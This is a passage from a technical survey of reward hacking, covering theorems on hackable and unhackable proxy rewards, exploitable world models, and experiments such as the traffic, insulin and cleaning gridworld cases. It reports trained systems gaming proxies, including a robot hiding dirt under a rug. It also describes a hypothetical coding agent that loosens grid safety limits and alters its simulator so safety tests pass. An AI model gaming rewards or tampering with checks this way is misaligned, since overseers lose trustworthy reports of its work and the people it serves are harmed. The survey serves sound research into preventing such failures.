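One natural response is to exclude policies that a competent learning algorithm would never settle on. Skalse and colleagues consider two such restrictions. One keeps only policies whose return is within some margin ε of the best. The other keeps only nearly deterministic policies, which in every state take one action with a probability at or above a fixed threshold below 1, such as 0.95.

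Theorem 1 applies to both sets, because each contains an open set. If we take the best deterministic policy and give every other action a tiny probability, the new policy is still nearly optimal and nearly deterministic, and so is every policy close enough to it. The visit counts of these policies contain a small ball, and the rest of the proof is unchanged. The same reasoning covers the set of all policies close enough to some trusted policy. Roughly speaking, the theorem applies to any set of policies that has volume.

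In the three-action example, the true reward and the proxy can rank even very good policies in opposite orders. A policy that gives a good answer with probability 0.98 and a bad one with probability 0.02 has a true return of 1.96 and a proxy return of 2.94. A policy that gives a good answer with probability 0.965 and a fair one with probability 0.035 has a true return of 1.965 and a proxy return of 2.93. Both are close to the best under both rewards, but the second has a higher true return and a lower proxy return than the first.

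This reversal lowers the true return by only 0.005. If every policy in the set is within ε of the best true return, no reversal can lower it by more than ε. A designer who can't measure the true return has to choose the set by proxy return, and then this limit no longer holds. In the boat race, the boat that circled in the lagoon scored higher than human players, so a set of policies with nearly the best score could include one that circles.

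### Why a patch almost never produces an equivalent reward

The theorem implies that the only useful unhackable proxies are those equivalent to the true reward. In the three-action example, the rewards equivalent to 0, 1, 2 are those that rise in equal steps from bad to fair to good, such as 5, 7, 9. Two numbers, the starting value and the step size, describe each of these rewards, while an arbitrary reward function for three actions needs three. The equivalent rewards therefore lie on part of a plane in three-dimensional space, and a point chosen at random from that space has zero probability of landing on it.

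The same count works for larger problems. Skalse and Abate (2022) proved the result mentioned earlier in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, that only potential-based shaping, positive scaling and average-preserving shifts of reward keep the ranking of all policies. The shifts make no difference once the reward is averaged for each state and action. Shaping has one free number per state and scaling adds one more, so with 10 states and 4 actions, the equivalent rewards form an 11-dimensional set within a 40-dimensional space.

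An unhackable result is so unlikely because a typical patch moves the proxy to another point in the 40-dimensional space, and unless the designer knows exactly which point to choose, it will fall outside the 11-dimensional set. "Almost never" is meant in the mathematical sense, so a patch can still succeed. A designer who knew that a good answer was worth exactly twice as much as a fair one could write 2. But a reward model learned from human comparisons has at least some error in its estimates, which is why Skalse and colleagues describe learned rewards as "almost certainly hackable".

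A patch can still bring the proxy closer to the true reward. Karwowski and colleagues measure the distance between two rewards by the angle between them, after removing the part of each reward that can't affect the ranking. The angle is zero exactly when the rewards rank all policies in the same order. In the three-action example, the patch reduces the angle from 10.9 degrees to 3.0.

Rough patches succeed in one case. With one state and two actions, policies differ only in the probability of the better action, so their visit counts vary along a single dimension. If the true rewards are 0 and 1, every proxy that gives the second action more than the first ranks policies as the true reward does, whether it gives the second action 0.2 or 300. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, show that the same holds for any set of policies whose visit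 counts all lie on one line. On such a set, a non-trivial proxy ranks the policies either exactly as the true reward does or in exactly the reverse order, so a designer only has to get the direction right. With a third action or a second state, the set of all policies has more than one dimension and this exception no longer applies.

### Learned models of the environment

Bhamidipaty and colleagues mainly study errors in world models, which predict the state that will follow each action. Some programs learn a world model and then plan or train inside it instead of in the real environment. A policy can exploit errors in a learned world model or a hand-written simulator just as it can exploit errors in a reward.

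The definition follows the one for rewards, but the reward stays fixed. The real transition rule takes the place of the true reward, and the world model's transition rule takes the place of the proxy. The two rules are exploitable if one policy has a higher return than another in reality but a lower return in the model.

The geometric proof doesn't carry over to this case. It relies on every policy having a single set of visit counts in which both returns are linear, which is true when two rewards share one environment. With two transition rules, the same policy has different visit counts in reality and in the model, so no single drawing has straight contours for both returns.

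Bhamidipaty and colleagues therefore work directly with the action probabilities. The return is a smooth function of them, though usually a curved one. At each policy it has a gradient, which is the direction of change that increases the return fastest. Two returns can have gradients that are related in three ways:

- If the gradients point in different directions and are not exact opposites, some direction of change raises one return and lowers the other. A small step forward and a small step back along that direction give a reversed pair.
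- If they point in exactly opposite directions, moving along either gradient does the same.
- If they point in the same direction at every policy in an open set, the two returns rank all policies alike.

Most of the proof deals with the last case. Each return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so a relationship between the returns that holds throughout a small region holds everywhere. The gradients of the two returns are therefore parallel at all policies that take every action with positive probability. This means that a path along a contour of one return also follows a contour of the other. Each contour is connected, so any two policies that tie under one return also tie under the other. Moving to a higher contour of one return also raises the other.

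This argument applies to any two returns, whether they differ in their transitions or in their rewards, so it also proves Theorem 1. In the three-action example, if probability can move from bad answers to fair or good ones, the true gradient is (1, 2) and the proxy gradient is (1, 3). These are not parallel at any policy, so reversed pairs exist near every policy that gives all three answers some probability. Patching the proxy to have gradient (1, 2.2) brings the gradients closer but does not make them parallel.

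For world models, every pair of transition rules is exploitable on any set of policies that contains an open set, unless both rules rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same return. As with rewards, such sets include the near-optimal policies and the nearly deterministic ones. A world model can therefore make very accurate predictions and still reverse the order of some policies.

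Almost any finite set of policies allows an unhackable proxy reward that is neither trivial nor equivalent, but Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample to the corresponding claim for world models. It has two states and two actions, and the program starts in either state with probability one half. Action 0 earns 1 in state 0, action 1 earns 1 in state 1, and everything else earns nothing. The set contains three policies. The first always takes the rewarded action, so with γ = 0.5 its return is 2 whatever the transitions are. The second never takes it, so its return is always 0. The third takes action 0 in both states. It spends some of its time in each state but earns only in state 0, so its return is between 0.5 and 1.5.

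Every possible world model ranks these three policies in the same order, so any unexploitable pair of models is also equivalent. The guarantee fails here, but harmlessly, because any world model would lead a designer to the right choice among the three policies. It is an open question whether some condition on the task and the policies would restore the guarantee.

Bhamidipaty and colleagues do offer a guarantee if the designer can tolerate small reversals. Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, and the model never misplaces more than a fraction δ of the probability of the next state. They call two transition rules ε-exploitable if there is a reversed pair of policies whose returns differ by more than ε both in reality and in the model. This is impossible whenever

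1/(1 − γ) < √(ε/δ)

The left side is roughly the number of steps over which rewards count. It is 10 when γ = 0.9 and 100 when γ = 0.99. The reversal this rule allows grows with the square of that number, from 100δ to 10,000δ.

They also prove a more exact bound. For a model with δ = 0.001, it gives an ε of about 0.09 at γ = 0.9, where returns run from 0 to 10, and about 9 at γ = 0.99, where they run from 0 to 100. The two differences in a reversed pair add up to at most twice the bound, so choosing by the model could lower the true return by up to about 0.18 in the shorter problem and 18 in the longer one. Relative to the range of returns, the same model error is therefore ten times as serious when the program plans ten times as far ahead. Some environments reach this worst-case bound, but in two three-state examples with very inaccurate models, the bounds were 8.79 and 8.52, while the models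 were exploitable only up to ε values of 0.66 and 4.35.

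## When does a hackable proxy do real harm?

Skalse and colleagues prove that almost every useful proxy is hackable over the set of all policies, so a designer can't use hackability to identify the dangerous ones. A proxy is hackable if it reverses the true reward's ranking of even one pair of policies. The reversal may lose almost no true reward, or may involve policies that training never reaches. Skalse and colleagues concede most of this, writing that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking".

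### Objections to the strict definition

The strict definition doesn't account for the size of the loss. Skalse and colleagues suggest an approximate version, which counts a reversal only if the two true returns differ by more than some margin ε. In the earlier three-answer example, with true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3, the true returns in a reversal can differ by up to about 1/3 before the patch and about 1/11 after it. With ε = 0.1, the original proxy therefore fails and the patched one passes.

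The definition is also symmetric, since swapping the true reward and the proxy changes nothing. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can therefore make a pair hackable even if training would never pass through it. For example, Skalse and colleagues note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to solve climate change along the way. They worry more about simple policies with low proxy and high true returns, because training may find one early and the designer may come to trust the proxy before further training lowers the true return.

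A probabilistic version would weight each reversal by how likely training is to encounter it, which requires an assumption about how training changes the policy. If each change were a small step in a random direction, the share of proxy-raising steps that lower the true return in the three-answer example would be the angle between the two rewards divided by 180 degrees. The patch reduced that angle from 10.9 to 3.0 degrees, so the share would fall from about 6 percent to 1.7 percent. In practice, training searches for high proxy returns instead of stepping at random, and in a larger problem the highest returns may be exactly where the proxy is wrong.

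Skalse and colleagues defend the strict version on the grounds that training is unpredictable. They cite Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot that learned to cartwheel when optimisation improved. The cartwheeling scored so far above all earlier policies that it broke the simulator. This unpredictability is a good reason to want an unhackable proxy, but it doesn't make a hackable one likely to do harm. The theorem rules out one kind of guarantee but doesn't determine what will happen in any particular training run.

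### Worse than a reference policy

*Correlated Proxies* uses the rival definition mentioned at the start, under which reward hacking occurs when the trained policy ends up with a lower true return than a reference policy. A reward function counts as a proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the states and actions the reference policy visits. A proxy is hackable if a policy with the highest possible proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy.

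The definition assumes that designers picture familiar behaviour when they write a reward. For example, average speed is a sensible proxy for short commutes as long as cars drive roughly as people would drive them. The definition allows the proxy and true rewards to differ by any amount in situations that the reference policy rarely or never meets, and in realistic cases those differences were often large.

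The two definitions can give different results for the same proxy. Suppose the reference policy gives bad, fair and good answers equally often, so its true return is 1. Now suppose there is a fourth answer, an exploit with a proxy reward of 5 and a true reward of 0. The reference policy gives it once in a thousand answers and splits the rest equally among the other three.

| Possible answers | Correlation under the reference policy | True return after full optimisation | Strict definition | Reference-based definition |
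|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad, fair, good | 0.98 | 2 | Hackable | Not hackable |
| Bad, fair, good, exploit | 0.97 | 0 | Hackable | Hackable |

The reference-based verdict is more useful here because only the second proxy leads to a bad policy. But the correlations are almost the same, so a designer who can measure only correlation would not see the danger. A high correlation gives a guarantee only when combined with a limit on how far the trained policy moves from the reference policy.

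Whether optimising the proxy counts as hacking also depends on how good the reference policy is. If the exploit had a true reward of 1.2, full optimisation would beat the reference policy and would not count as hacking, even though a true return of 2 was available. A designer can use the threshold to check whether training improved on the reference policy, but not to measure how much value was lost.

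### Nine faulty proxies

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, ran an early systematic test. They wrote nine faulty proxies for four simulated tasks: traffic control, pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and the Atari game Riverraid. For each proxy they trained policies of increasing size, the largest with 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest. In five of the nine settings the true reward fell as the proxy reward rose, and in four of those five it fell suddenly at a certain size.

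In one traffic setting, the true reward included short commutes and the proxy used high average speed instead. Smaller networks learned to merge a car onto the highway, slightly slowing the traffic already there. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. The many cars on the highway then drove faster, which raised the average speed, but the people in the stopped car never arrived.

The nine settings do not give a general rate of hacking, since Pan and colleagues designed the proxies to be faulty. The count also depends on some debatable choices. In the insulin setting, the proxy was the patient's health risk and the true reward was the cost of treatment, so a policy that made the patient safer at greater expense counted as a failure. *Correlated Proxies* uses the same simulator with health as the true reward and cost as the proxy. One Riverraid proxy counted as harmless when the networks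 grew, but its true reward eventually fell when training continued longer.

Pan and colleagues found a positive correlation between proxy and true reward in most of the settings with hacking, so a positive correlation did not prevent it. They measured the correlation over 30 runs of each policy they examined. Sudden drops in the true reward were also hard to detect without access to it. The team tried three detectors that compared a policy's actions with those of a trusted policy, and each scored below 60 percent on at least one of five tests, where guessing would score 50 percent.

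*Correlated Proxies* gives a clearer idea of the size of the harm, because it compares training on the proxy with both the reference policy and training on the true reward. Three of its five environments come from Pan and colleagues. In the chatbot setting, a large reward model takes the place of the true reward and a smaller one is the proxy. In the gardening setting, a robot should water tomatoes but gets extra proxy reward for standing in a sprinkler, where every plant looks watered. The figures are median true rewards over five training runs:

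| Environment | Reference policy | Trained on the proxy | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | Not run |
| Gardening | 5.86 | 2.35 | 8.54 |

The scales differ between rows, but each row's loss can be compared with the gain that was available. In traffic, training on the proxy lost about 41 times as much as training on the true reward gained. The ratio was about 18 for insulin, 1.8 for the pandemic and 1.3 for gardening. The damage from hackable proxies can therefore range from moderate to enormous, even in environments that researchers picked because hacking was likely.

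### Proxies that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proved that under certain conditions the damage has no limit. In its model, a person values several attributes of the world, and more of each is better. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one attribute means less of another. A robot maximises a proxy that includes only some of the attributes. The omitted ones don't count toward the proxy, so the robot reduces them whenever that increases the included ones. If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its lowest possible level.

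Their example is a system that recommends content. The true value is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The designers include only revenue, which is easy to measure, and quality, which is costly to measure. They leave out diversity, which is also costly to measure, and well-being, which is extremely hard to measure. Suppose revenue and quality start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each:

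| Stage | Revenue and quality | Diversity and well-being | Proxy value | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 each | 7 each | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 each | 0 each | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the proxy is a good guide, because revenue and quality are scarce and can be increased with little loss of diversity and well-being. After the midpoint, that loss outweighs each further gain.

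The loss in this example is modest because diversity and well-being fall no lower than 0. For the true value to fall below any given level, at least one attribute omitted from the proxy must be able to fall far enough. Pushing the world too far in any direction must also eventually make it impossible or undesirable, and the robot must pursue one fixed proxy as far as it can. Unlimited loss is not guaranteed if any of these conditions is missing.

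Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also consider a designer who can act on the last premise by changing the proxy along the way. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the value gained from a small increase in it, divided by the resources that increase uses. At the start of the example, revenue and quality each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two attributes have about 0.07, so the proxy contains the right pair. At the midpoint, all four sensitivities are 0.1, and the designer should stop the system or change the proxy.

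"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that a proxy containing the most sensitive attributes guarantees an improvement for a short time, as long as the robot wastes nothing and moves slowly enough for the designer to react. Without the condition on waste, the robot could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off at once. If the robot can also hold chosen attributes constant, the designer can let it repeatedly trade the most sensitive attribute against the least sensitive one until it reaches the best possible state.

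This result is hopeful for designers who revise their rewards repeatedly, but it requires them to know at every stage how much each attribute matters, including those they left out of the proxy. A designer who learns of a problem only when an exploit appears knows much less.

### A small average error

A proxy can also include every attribute but simplify how they combine. Neth raised this in a 2026 criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, which covers only proxies that drop attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) notes this criticism and studies a proxy that is correct almost everywhere.

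In Cross and colleagues' simplest model, the world has a finite number of states, each with a true value between 0 and 1. Developers test the proxy and accept it if its value is wrong in at most a fraction β of the states. Cross and colleagues call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it without limit drives the true value down to its minimum, whatever the method of optimisation. They proved that if no state has the perfect value of 1, the test rules out catastrophic proxies only when β is less than one divided by the number of states. A β that small allows no errors, which is necessary because a single error could give the worst state the top score.

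One example is a railway junction with two switches, which have four possible settings. Three settings have true values of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the fourth, which makes two trains crash, has a true value of 0. If a proxy is right about the first three but gives the crash a value of 1, fully optimising it causes the crash. Ten switches would have 1,024 settings, so a proxy with one such error would be wrong about less than 0.1 percent of them, and its average error would be less than 0.001. Full optimisation would still cause the crash. If the best setting were again worth 0.9, the regret, which is the best achievable true return minus the true return the policy achieves, would be 0.9.

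An average error can be this misleading because it depends on how often each state occurs in the test, and optimisation changes those frequencies. In the four-answer example, the exploit has an error of 5 but occurs only once in a thousand answers under the reference policy, so it adds just 0.005 to the proxy's average error. After full optimisation, every answer is the exploit and the average error is 5. A reward model with a low error on its training data can fail the same way.

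The result depends on two strong assumptions, that the optimiser can reach every state and that it optimises without limit. It also concerns the worst proxy that could pass the test, and a typical one may be much better. A catastrophic proxy needs more errors if people regard some states as perfect. Because no score can exceed 1, the proxy must undervalue every perfect state as well as overvalue the worst one. If 100 of the 1,024 settings were perfect, it would need at least 101 errors, or almost 10 percent. But in a second model, where the states form a continuous range and the test tolerates small differences, Cross and colleagues found that catastrophic proxies exist however strict the test is.

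### How much a designer would have to specify

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much information a reward function must contain before a highly capable system can safely maximise it. One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid. It earns reward for keeping outages rare and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so the tests still pass. Marklund and colleagues accept that a designer can usually patch any one failure after identifying it, but they argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

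Their main theorem gives a minimum number of bits of information about the true reward that a safe proxy must contain:

bits ≥ (1/p) × D

Here p is the highest chance, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one chosen outcome. D is a KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. It compares two coin tosses, one that succeeds with probability v and one with probability q:

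D = v log₂(v/q) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − q))

The number v is the level of true reward that separates safety from catastrophe, and q is slightly more than the average true reward from maximising an arbitrary, uninformed reward function. D measures roughly how much information is needed to pick out one acceptable outcome. The agent may be unable to bring that outcome about, so the designer also has to supply about 1/p alternatives.

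The bound is enormous only for some values of these numbers. With v = 0.5 and q = 0.001, D is about 4 bits. If the agent could bring about any given outcome in only one in a billion environments, the bound would be about 4 billion bits, or half a gigabyte, which is not prohibitive. Marklund and colleagues get millions or billions of terabytes because in their example an outcome is a long record of prompts, data and test logs, and they suppose that specifying one could take terabytes. For D to reach terabytes, q would have to be close to 1 divided by 2 to the power of several trillion.

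Acceptable outcomes may well be that rare among all conceivable records, most of which are meaningless noise, but a short rule could exclude most of the noise at once. The theorem does not allow for such rules because it treats the true rewards of different outcomes as independent, so knowing one doesn't help predict the others. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limit and extend the theorem to groups of outcomes that share a reward. However, the rewards of different groups are still independent, and this assumption is the main reason the bound is so large.

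The theorem also requires that the reward depends only on outcomes, not on how the agent achieves them, that the designer fixes the reward before the agent learns about its environment, and that the agent finds the best policy for that reward. Repeated patching violates the condition that the reward is fixed in advance. Marklund and colleagues expect continual updates to reduce the burden on the designer, but leave open when those updates would prevent a catastrophe.

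A companion theorem drops the assumption that the agent finds the best policy. It states that for any budget of bits, however small, some proxy combined with some limited degree of optimisation does better than the best policy chosen with no information. This requires only that the policies that look equally good without information sometimes differ in true value. The theorem proves that a safe and useful amount of optimisation exists, but it doesn't show how to find that amount or how large the gain would be.

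### Errors that are harmless or helpful

Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study a specific training process instead of its theoretical limit. They analyse policy gradient methods, which developers commonly use to train language models. In the simplest version of their model there is one prompt and a fixed set of answers. The model has an internal score for each answer, and a higher score makes the answer more probable. During training, this score changes at the rate:

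probability of the answer × (its proxy reward − the current average proxy reward)

Training makes an answer less probable if its proxy reward is below the average, so it usually doesn't matter if that reward is wrong. An answer that is very improbable at the start also has little effect, even if its proxy reward is far too high, but only for a limited time. Shang and colleagues' proof requires the starting probability to be below a threshold that shrinks exponentially as training gets longer. This helps reconcile their result with that of Cross and colleagues, since a rare exploit that is harmless in a short run can become decisive if training continues without limit.

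Some errors in the proxy even help. In one of their experiments, the best answer has a true reward of 1, a mediocre answer has 0.8 and all others have −1. Suppose their starting probabilities are 1, 30 and 69 percent, which makes the average reward −0.44. An answer's score changes at a rate equal to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average. The mediocre answer's score therefore rises at 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as fast as the best answer's, which rises at 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144. The policy soon gives the mediocre answer almost every time, and then learning nearly stops. If the proxy wrongly gives the mediocre answer −1, its score falls from the start and the policy moves directly towards the best answer. Shang and colleagues proved that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the best answer is improbable enough at the start.

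This helpful proxy is hackable by both the strict definition and the approximate one. Always giving the mediocre answer has a true return of 0.8 and a proxy return of −1. Giving the best answer a tenth of the time and bad answers otherwise has a true and a proxy return of −0.8. The proxy ranks the second policy higher, although its true return is 1.6 lower on a scale that is 2 wide. A proxy equivalent to the true reward can nevertheless be worse for training. Dividing every reward by 1,000 preserves the ranking of all policies but makes learning a thousand times slower in this model.

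Shang and colleagues tested the idea on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model that had to satisfy two constraints in each answer. When one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, giving half the reward for meeting either one sometimes led the model to learn only the easier one. Rewarding only fully correct answers could teach it to meet both. There were exceptions, including cases where the half rewards worked and the stricter reward failed.

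They also trained four language models with 13 reward models each, to see whether a reward model's accuracy predicts how much training on it will help. Accuracy is usually measured by how often the reward model ranks the better answer first. An adjusted measure, which excludes errors that are probably harmless, was usually a better predictor. But its correlation with the actual improvement stayed below 0.4 and was negative in some settings, so even the adjusted measure is a poor guide to what a reward model will do in training.

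## What can restricting the set of policies guarantee?

Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting either the set of possible policies or the amount of optimisation. Limiting the policies looks promising because their impossibility result, Theorem 1, applies only to sets of policies with some volume, which finite sets lack.

### Finite sets of policies

Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues, in its corrected form, reads:

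For any true reward and any finite set of policies whose visit counts do not all lie on one line, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward.

The theorem covers the set of all deterministic policies, which is finite whenever the states and actions are. The proof gradually changes the true reward into its negative, which reverses every strict preference. Returns change continuously, so each preference must become a tie before it reverses. The reward at the first tie has lost at least one of the original preferences and reversed none.

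The two-state example shows this at work. Suppose its rewards are as before, except that the true reward for action 0 in state 1 is 1 instead of 2. In other words, the true reward includes a penalty of 1 on that action. A designer who doesn't know this tries penalties of other sizes:

| Penalty | Always action 0 | Always stay | Always action 1 | Always switch | Compared with the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
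| −1 (a bonus) | 1.5 | 1 | 3 | 6 | Reverses a preference |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 | Creates a tie |
| 1 (true reward) | 0.5 | 1 | 3 | 4 | Identical |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 3 | Creates a tie |
| 3 | −0.5 | 1 | 3 | 2 | Reverses a preference |

Over these four policies, any penalty from 0 to 2 is safe. Over all stochastic policies, only a penalty of exactly 1 is.

The gradual change must also avoid trivial rewards, because otherwise the first tie could be between all the policies at once. In this example, a reward's ranking depends on the two weights it puts on the visit counts u and v. The true reward has weights (4, −1), its negative has weights (−4, 1), and a reward is trivial only if both weights are 0. In the plane of possible weights, a path from (4, −1) to (−4, 1) can go around (0, 0).

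### The correction for policies on a line

The original theorem required only two policies with different visit counts. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* points out that this is not enough if all the visit counts lie on one line, because any two non-trivial rewards then either agree on every pair of policies or conflict on every pair.

The path in the proof fails on such a set because, with only one weight, any path from a positive number to a negative one passes through zero, where the reward is trivial. Any two points lie on a line, so the original theorem was wrong for every set of two policies with a non-trivial true reward. Three policies are enough if their visit counts form a triangle.

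### Simplification

A simplification is an unhackable proxy that turns some of the true reward's strict preferences into ties, reverses none of them and keeps all existing ties. Other unhackable proxies may break existing ties. A simplification is closer to what designers have in mind when they leave out details, but it is harder to achieve.

For the cleaning robot with three rooms worth 1 each, the proxy that assigns the kitchen no value is unhackable as long as the robot never acts at random. It is not a simplification, though, because it scores cleaning only the attic above cleaning only the kitchen, while the true reward is the same for both. This true reward has no non-trivial simplification, because any proxy that preserves its ties must assign the three rooms equal value.

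If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are worth 1, 2 and 4, the eight possible sets of rooms have true returns from 0 to 7, without ties. A designer might decide that the attic doesn't matter once the other two rooms are clean, but the only way to express this is to value the attic at 0 in every case. The returns become 0, 0, 2, 2, 4, 4, 6 and 6, which is a simplification. Skalse and colleagues picture the eight policies as the corners of a cube, which this simplification flattens into a square. Ignoring the bedroom as well flattens the square into a line, and the only further simplification is the trivial reward.

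Theorem 3 gives a general test for finite sets of policies:

1. Group the policies by true return, so that each group contains policies that tie.
2. Within each group, take the differences between the policies' visit counts. Let t be the number of independent directions among all these differences.
3. Let d be the dimension of the smallest flat space that contains all the visit counts: 1 for a line, 2 for a plane and so on.

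A non-trivial simplification exists exactly when

t ≤ d − 2

A reward's ranking of policies depends on d weights, and keeping the existing ties fixes t of them. If only one weight remains free, the designer can only multiply the true reward by a number. A positive number leaves the ranking unchanged, zero makes the reward trivial, and a negative number reverses the ranking. With two free weights, the designer can rotate the reward until a new tie appears, as in the proof of Theorem 2.

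In the cleaning robot example, the weights are the values of the three rooms, so d = 3. Room values of 1, 2 and 4 give t = 0, and the reward passes the test. If the attic's value is changed to 0, t is 1 and the reward still passes. If the bedroom's value is also 0, t is 2 and the reward fails. A reward that values all three rooms equally also fails.

The condition printed in the paper is slightly too permissive. It uses the number of linearly independent visit-count vectors where it should use d. That number is d + 1, because every policy's visit counts add up to the same positive total, so the flat space containing them does not pass through the origin. For two policies with different returns, the printed condition is 0 ≤ 2 − 2, which holds even though the only possible new tie, between those two policies, makes the proxy trivial.

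Corollary 3 of the paper has the same fault as Theorem 2. It states that a non-trivial simplification exists for any finite set of two or more policies that all have different returns, but it also needs the condition that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. With that condition, d is at least 2, t is 0, and the test succeeds.

### The orderings of four policies

Four policies can have 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orderings without ties. For the deterministic policies of the two-state example, Skalse and colleagues found by computer that only 12 of these come from some reward function. The visit counts explain why, since they force the four returns to satisfy

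always switch + 3 × always stay = 2 × always action 0 + 2 × always action 1

For instance, if a reward function ranks "always action 0" and "always action 1" above staying, it must rank switching above all three.

The table lists six of the 12 possible orderings from worst to best, and the other six are their reversals. In each one, exactly two pairs can become ties without making the reward trivial:

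| Ordering | First possible tie | Second possible tie |
|---|---|---|
| action 0 < stay < action 1 < switch | action 1 = switch | action 0 = stay |
| stay < action 0 < action 1 < switch | action 0 = stay | action 0 = action 1 |
| stay < action 1 < action 0 < switch | action 0 = action 1 | action 1 = stay |
| action 1 < stay < action 0 < switch | action 1 = stay | action 0 = switch |
| action 1 < stay < switch < action 0 | action 0 = switch | stay = switch |
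| action 1 < switch < stay < action 0 | stay = switch | action 1 = switch |

The second tie in each row is the first tie in the next, because a reward that turns steadily in one direction passes through the orderings in this sequence, with a tie at each border between them. After six orderings it reaches the reverse of the first, so a full turn crosses 12 borders. This agrees with *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, an earlier workshop version of the paper, which counts 24 possible orderings, 12 of them with a tie.

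Making three of the policies equal forces the fourth to be equal too, so a reward that already has one tie has no non-trivial simplification. The corrected test gives the right answer here, since t is 1 and d is 2, whereas the printed test gives 1 ≤ 3 − 2 and wrongly predicts a simplification.

### Infinite sets without volume

Some infinite sets of policies, like a line segment within a plane, are too thin to contain an open set. Skalse and colleagues show that some of these sets allow a nontrivial unhackable proxy and others don't. For example, suppose the program that gives a bad, fair or good answer has true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 1, 1 and 2. The proxy then ignores the difference between bad and fair answers.

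Suppose one set of policies contains "always good" and every random mixture of bad and fair answers. The mixtures have true returns between 0 and 1 and a proxy return of 1, while "always good" has a return of 2 on both. On this set, the proxy is a simplification of the true reward.

Let the other set contain "always fair" and every mixture of bad and good answers. A policy that gives a good answer 20 percent of the time and a bad one otherwise has a true return of 0.4 and a proxy return of 1.2. "Always fair" has a return of 1 on both, so the proxy reverses their order. No other proxy does better. Under the true reward, "always fair" ties with tossing a coin between good and bad. A proxy that breaks this tie reverses the order of "always fair" and some mixture close to the coin toss. A proxy that keeps the tie must put fair exactly halfway between bad and good, so it ranks the policies exactly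 as the true reward does, ranks them in reverse, or is trivial.

Skalse and colleagues have no general rule for telling the two kinds of set apart.

### Why Theorem 2 is hard to use

The proof of Theorem 2 starts from the true reward and alters it until a tie appears, so a designer who doesn't know the true reward can't use this method. The theorem guarantees that a safe proxy exists but gives no way to recognise one. In the later summary, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse adds that such a proxy is essentially a small perturbation of the true reward and that the result is therefore unlikely to help much in practice.

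How small the perturbation must be depends on how many policies the set contains. In the three-answer problem, fix the proxy rewards for bad and fair answers at 0 and 1. The safe values for a good answer, whose true reward is 2, are then:

| Probabilities the program can use | Number of policies | Safe proxy rewards for a good answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | 3 | 1 or more |
| Multiples of 0.1 | 66 | 1.8 to 2.25 |
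| Multiples of 0.01 | 5,151 | 1.98 to 2.02 |
| Any | Infinitely many | Exactly 2 |

With three policies, even a very rough proxy is safe. The patched value of 2.2 from the earlier example is safe with multiples of 0.1 but not with multiples of 0.01.

Neural networks are close to the last row. A language model picks each word at random according to probabilities that training changes in tiny steps. Computers store numbers with limited precision, so the set of policies is finite, but they are so closely spaced that the safe range is negligible. A designer can make the finished program deterministic by having it always take the most probable action. But the algorithm will still have compared stochastic policies during training, and the set of deterministic policies is often enormous. With ten states and four actions, there are already more than a million.

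### Hard constraints

Designers can also restrict policies by rule. The standard framework for this is the constrained Markov decision process. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020), a blog post by Csaba Szepesvári, describes it as an ordinary decision process with several reward functions, one to maximise and the others to restrict policies. A typical constraint keeps an expected total, such as the number of collisions, below a limit.

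That total is linear in the visit counts, so the limit makes a flat cut through the solid of visit counts and removes one side. The remaining piece normally still has volume, so Theorem 1 applies to it. A constraint can therefore exclude the worst exploits, but the proxy stays hackable over the remaining policies. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) likewise notes that a program can satisfy every safety constraint and still exploit a faulty reward. In the boat race, a boat could obey rules against collisions, fires and driving the wrong way and still circle in the lagoon.

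A constraint gives a stronger guarantee if it directly limits the gap between the proxy and the true reward. Osei (2026) built a small example in *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld*. A robot moves on a 25-cell grid with four pieces of dirt and a bin. It can carry dirt to the bin, one piece at a time, or hide it under a rug. The proxy reward comes from a cheap sensor that counts cells that don't look dirty. The true reward counts deliveries to the bin. A program trained on the proxy alone hid two pieces and delivered none.

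Osei then defined a cost of 1 for each piece the robot covers, plus 1 if it is still carrying a piece when time runs out. For every piece that disappears from the sensor's view, the robot has delivered it, covered it or kept hold of it. So in every run:

Rise in the sensor's count = deliveries + cost

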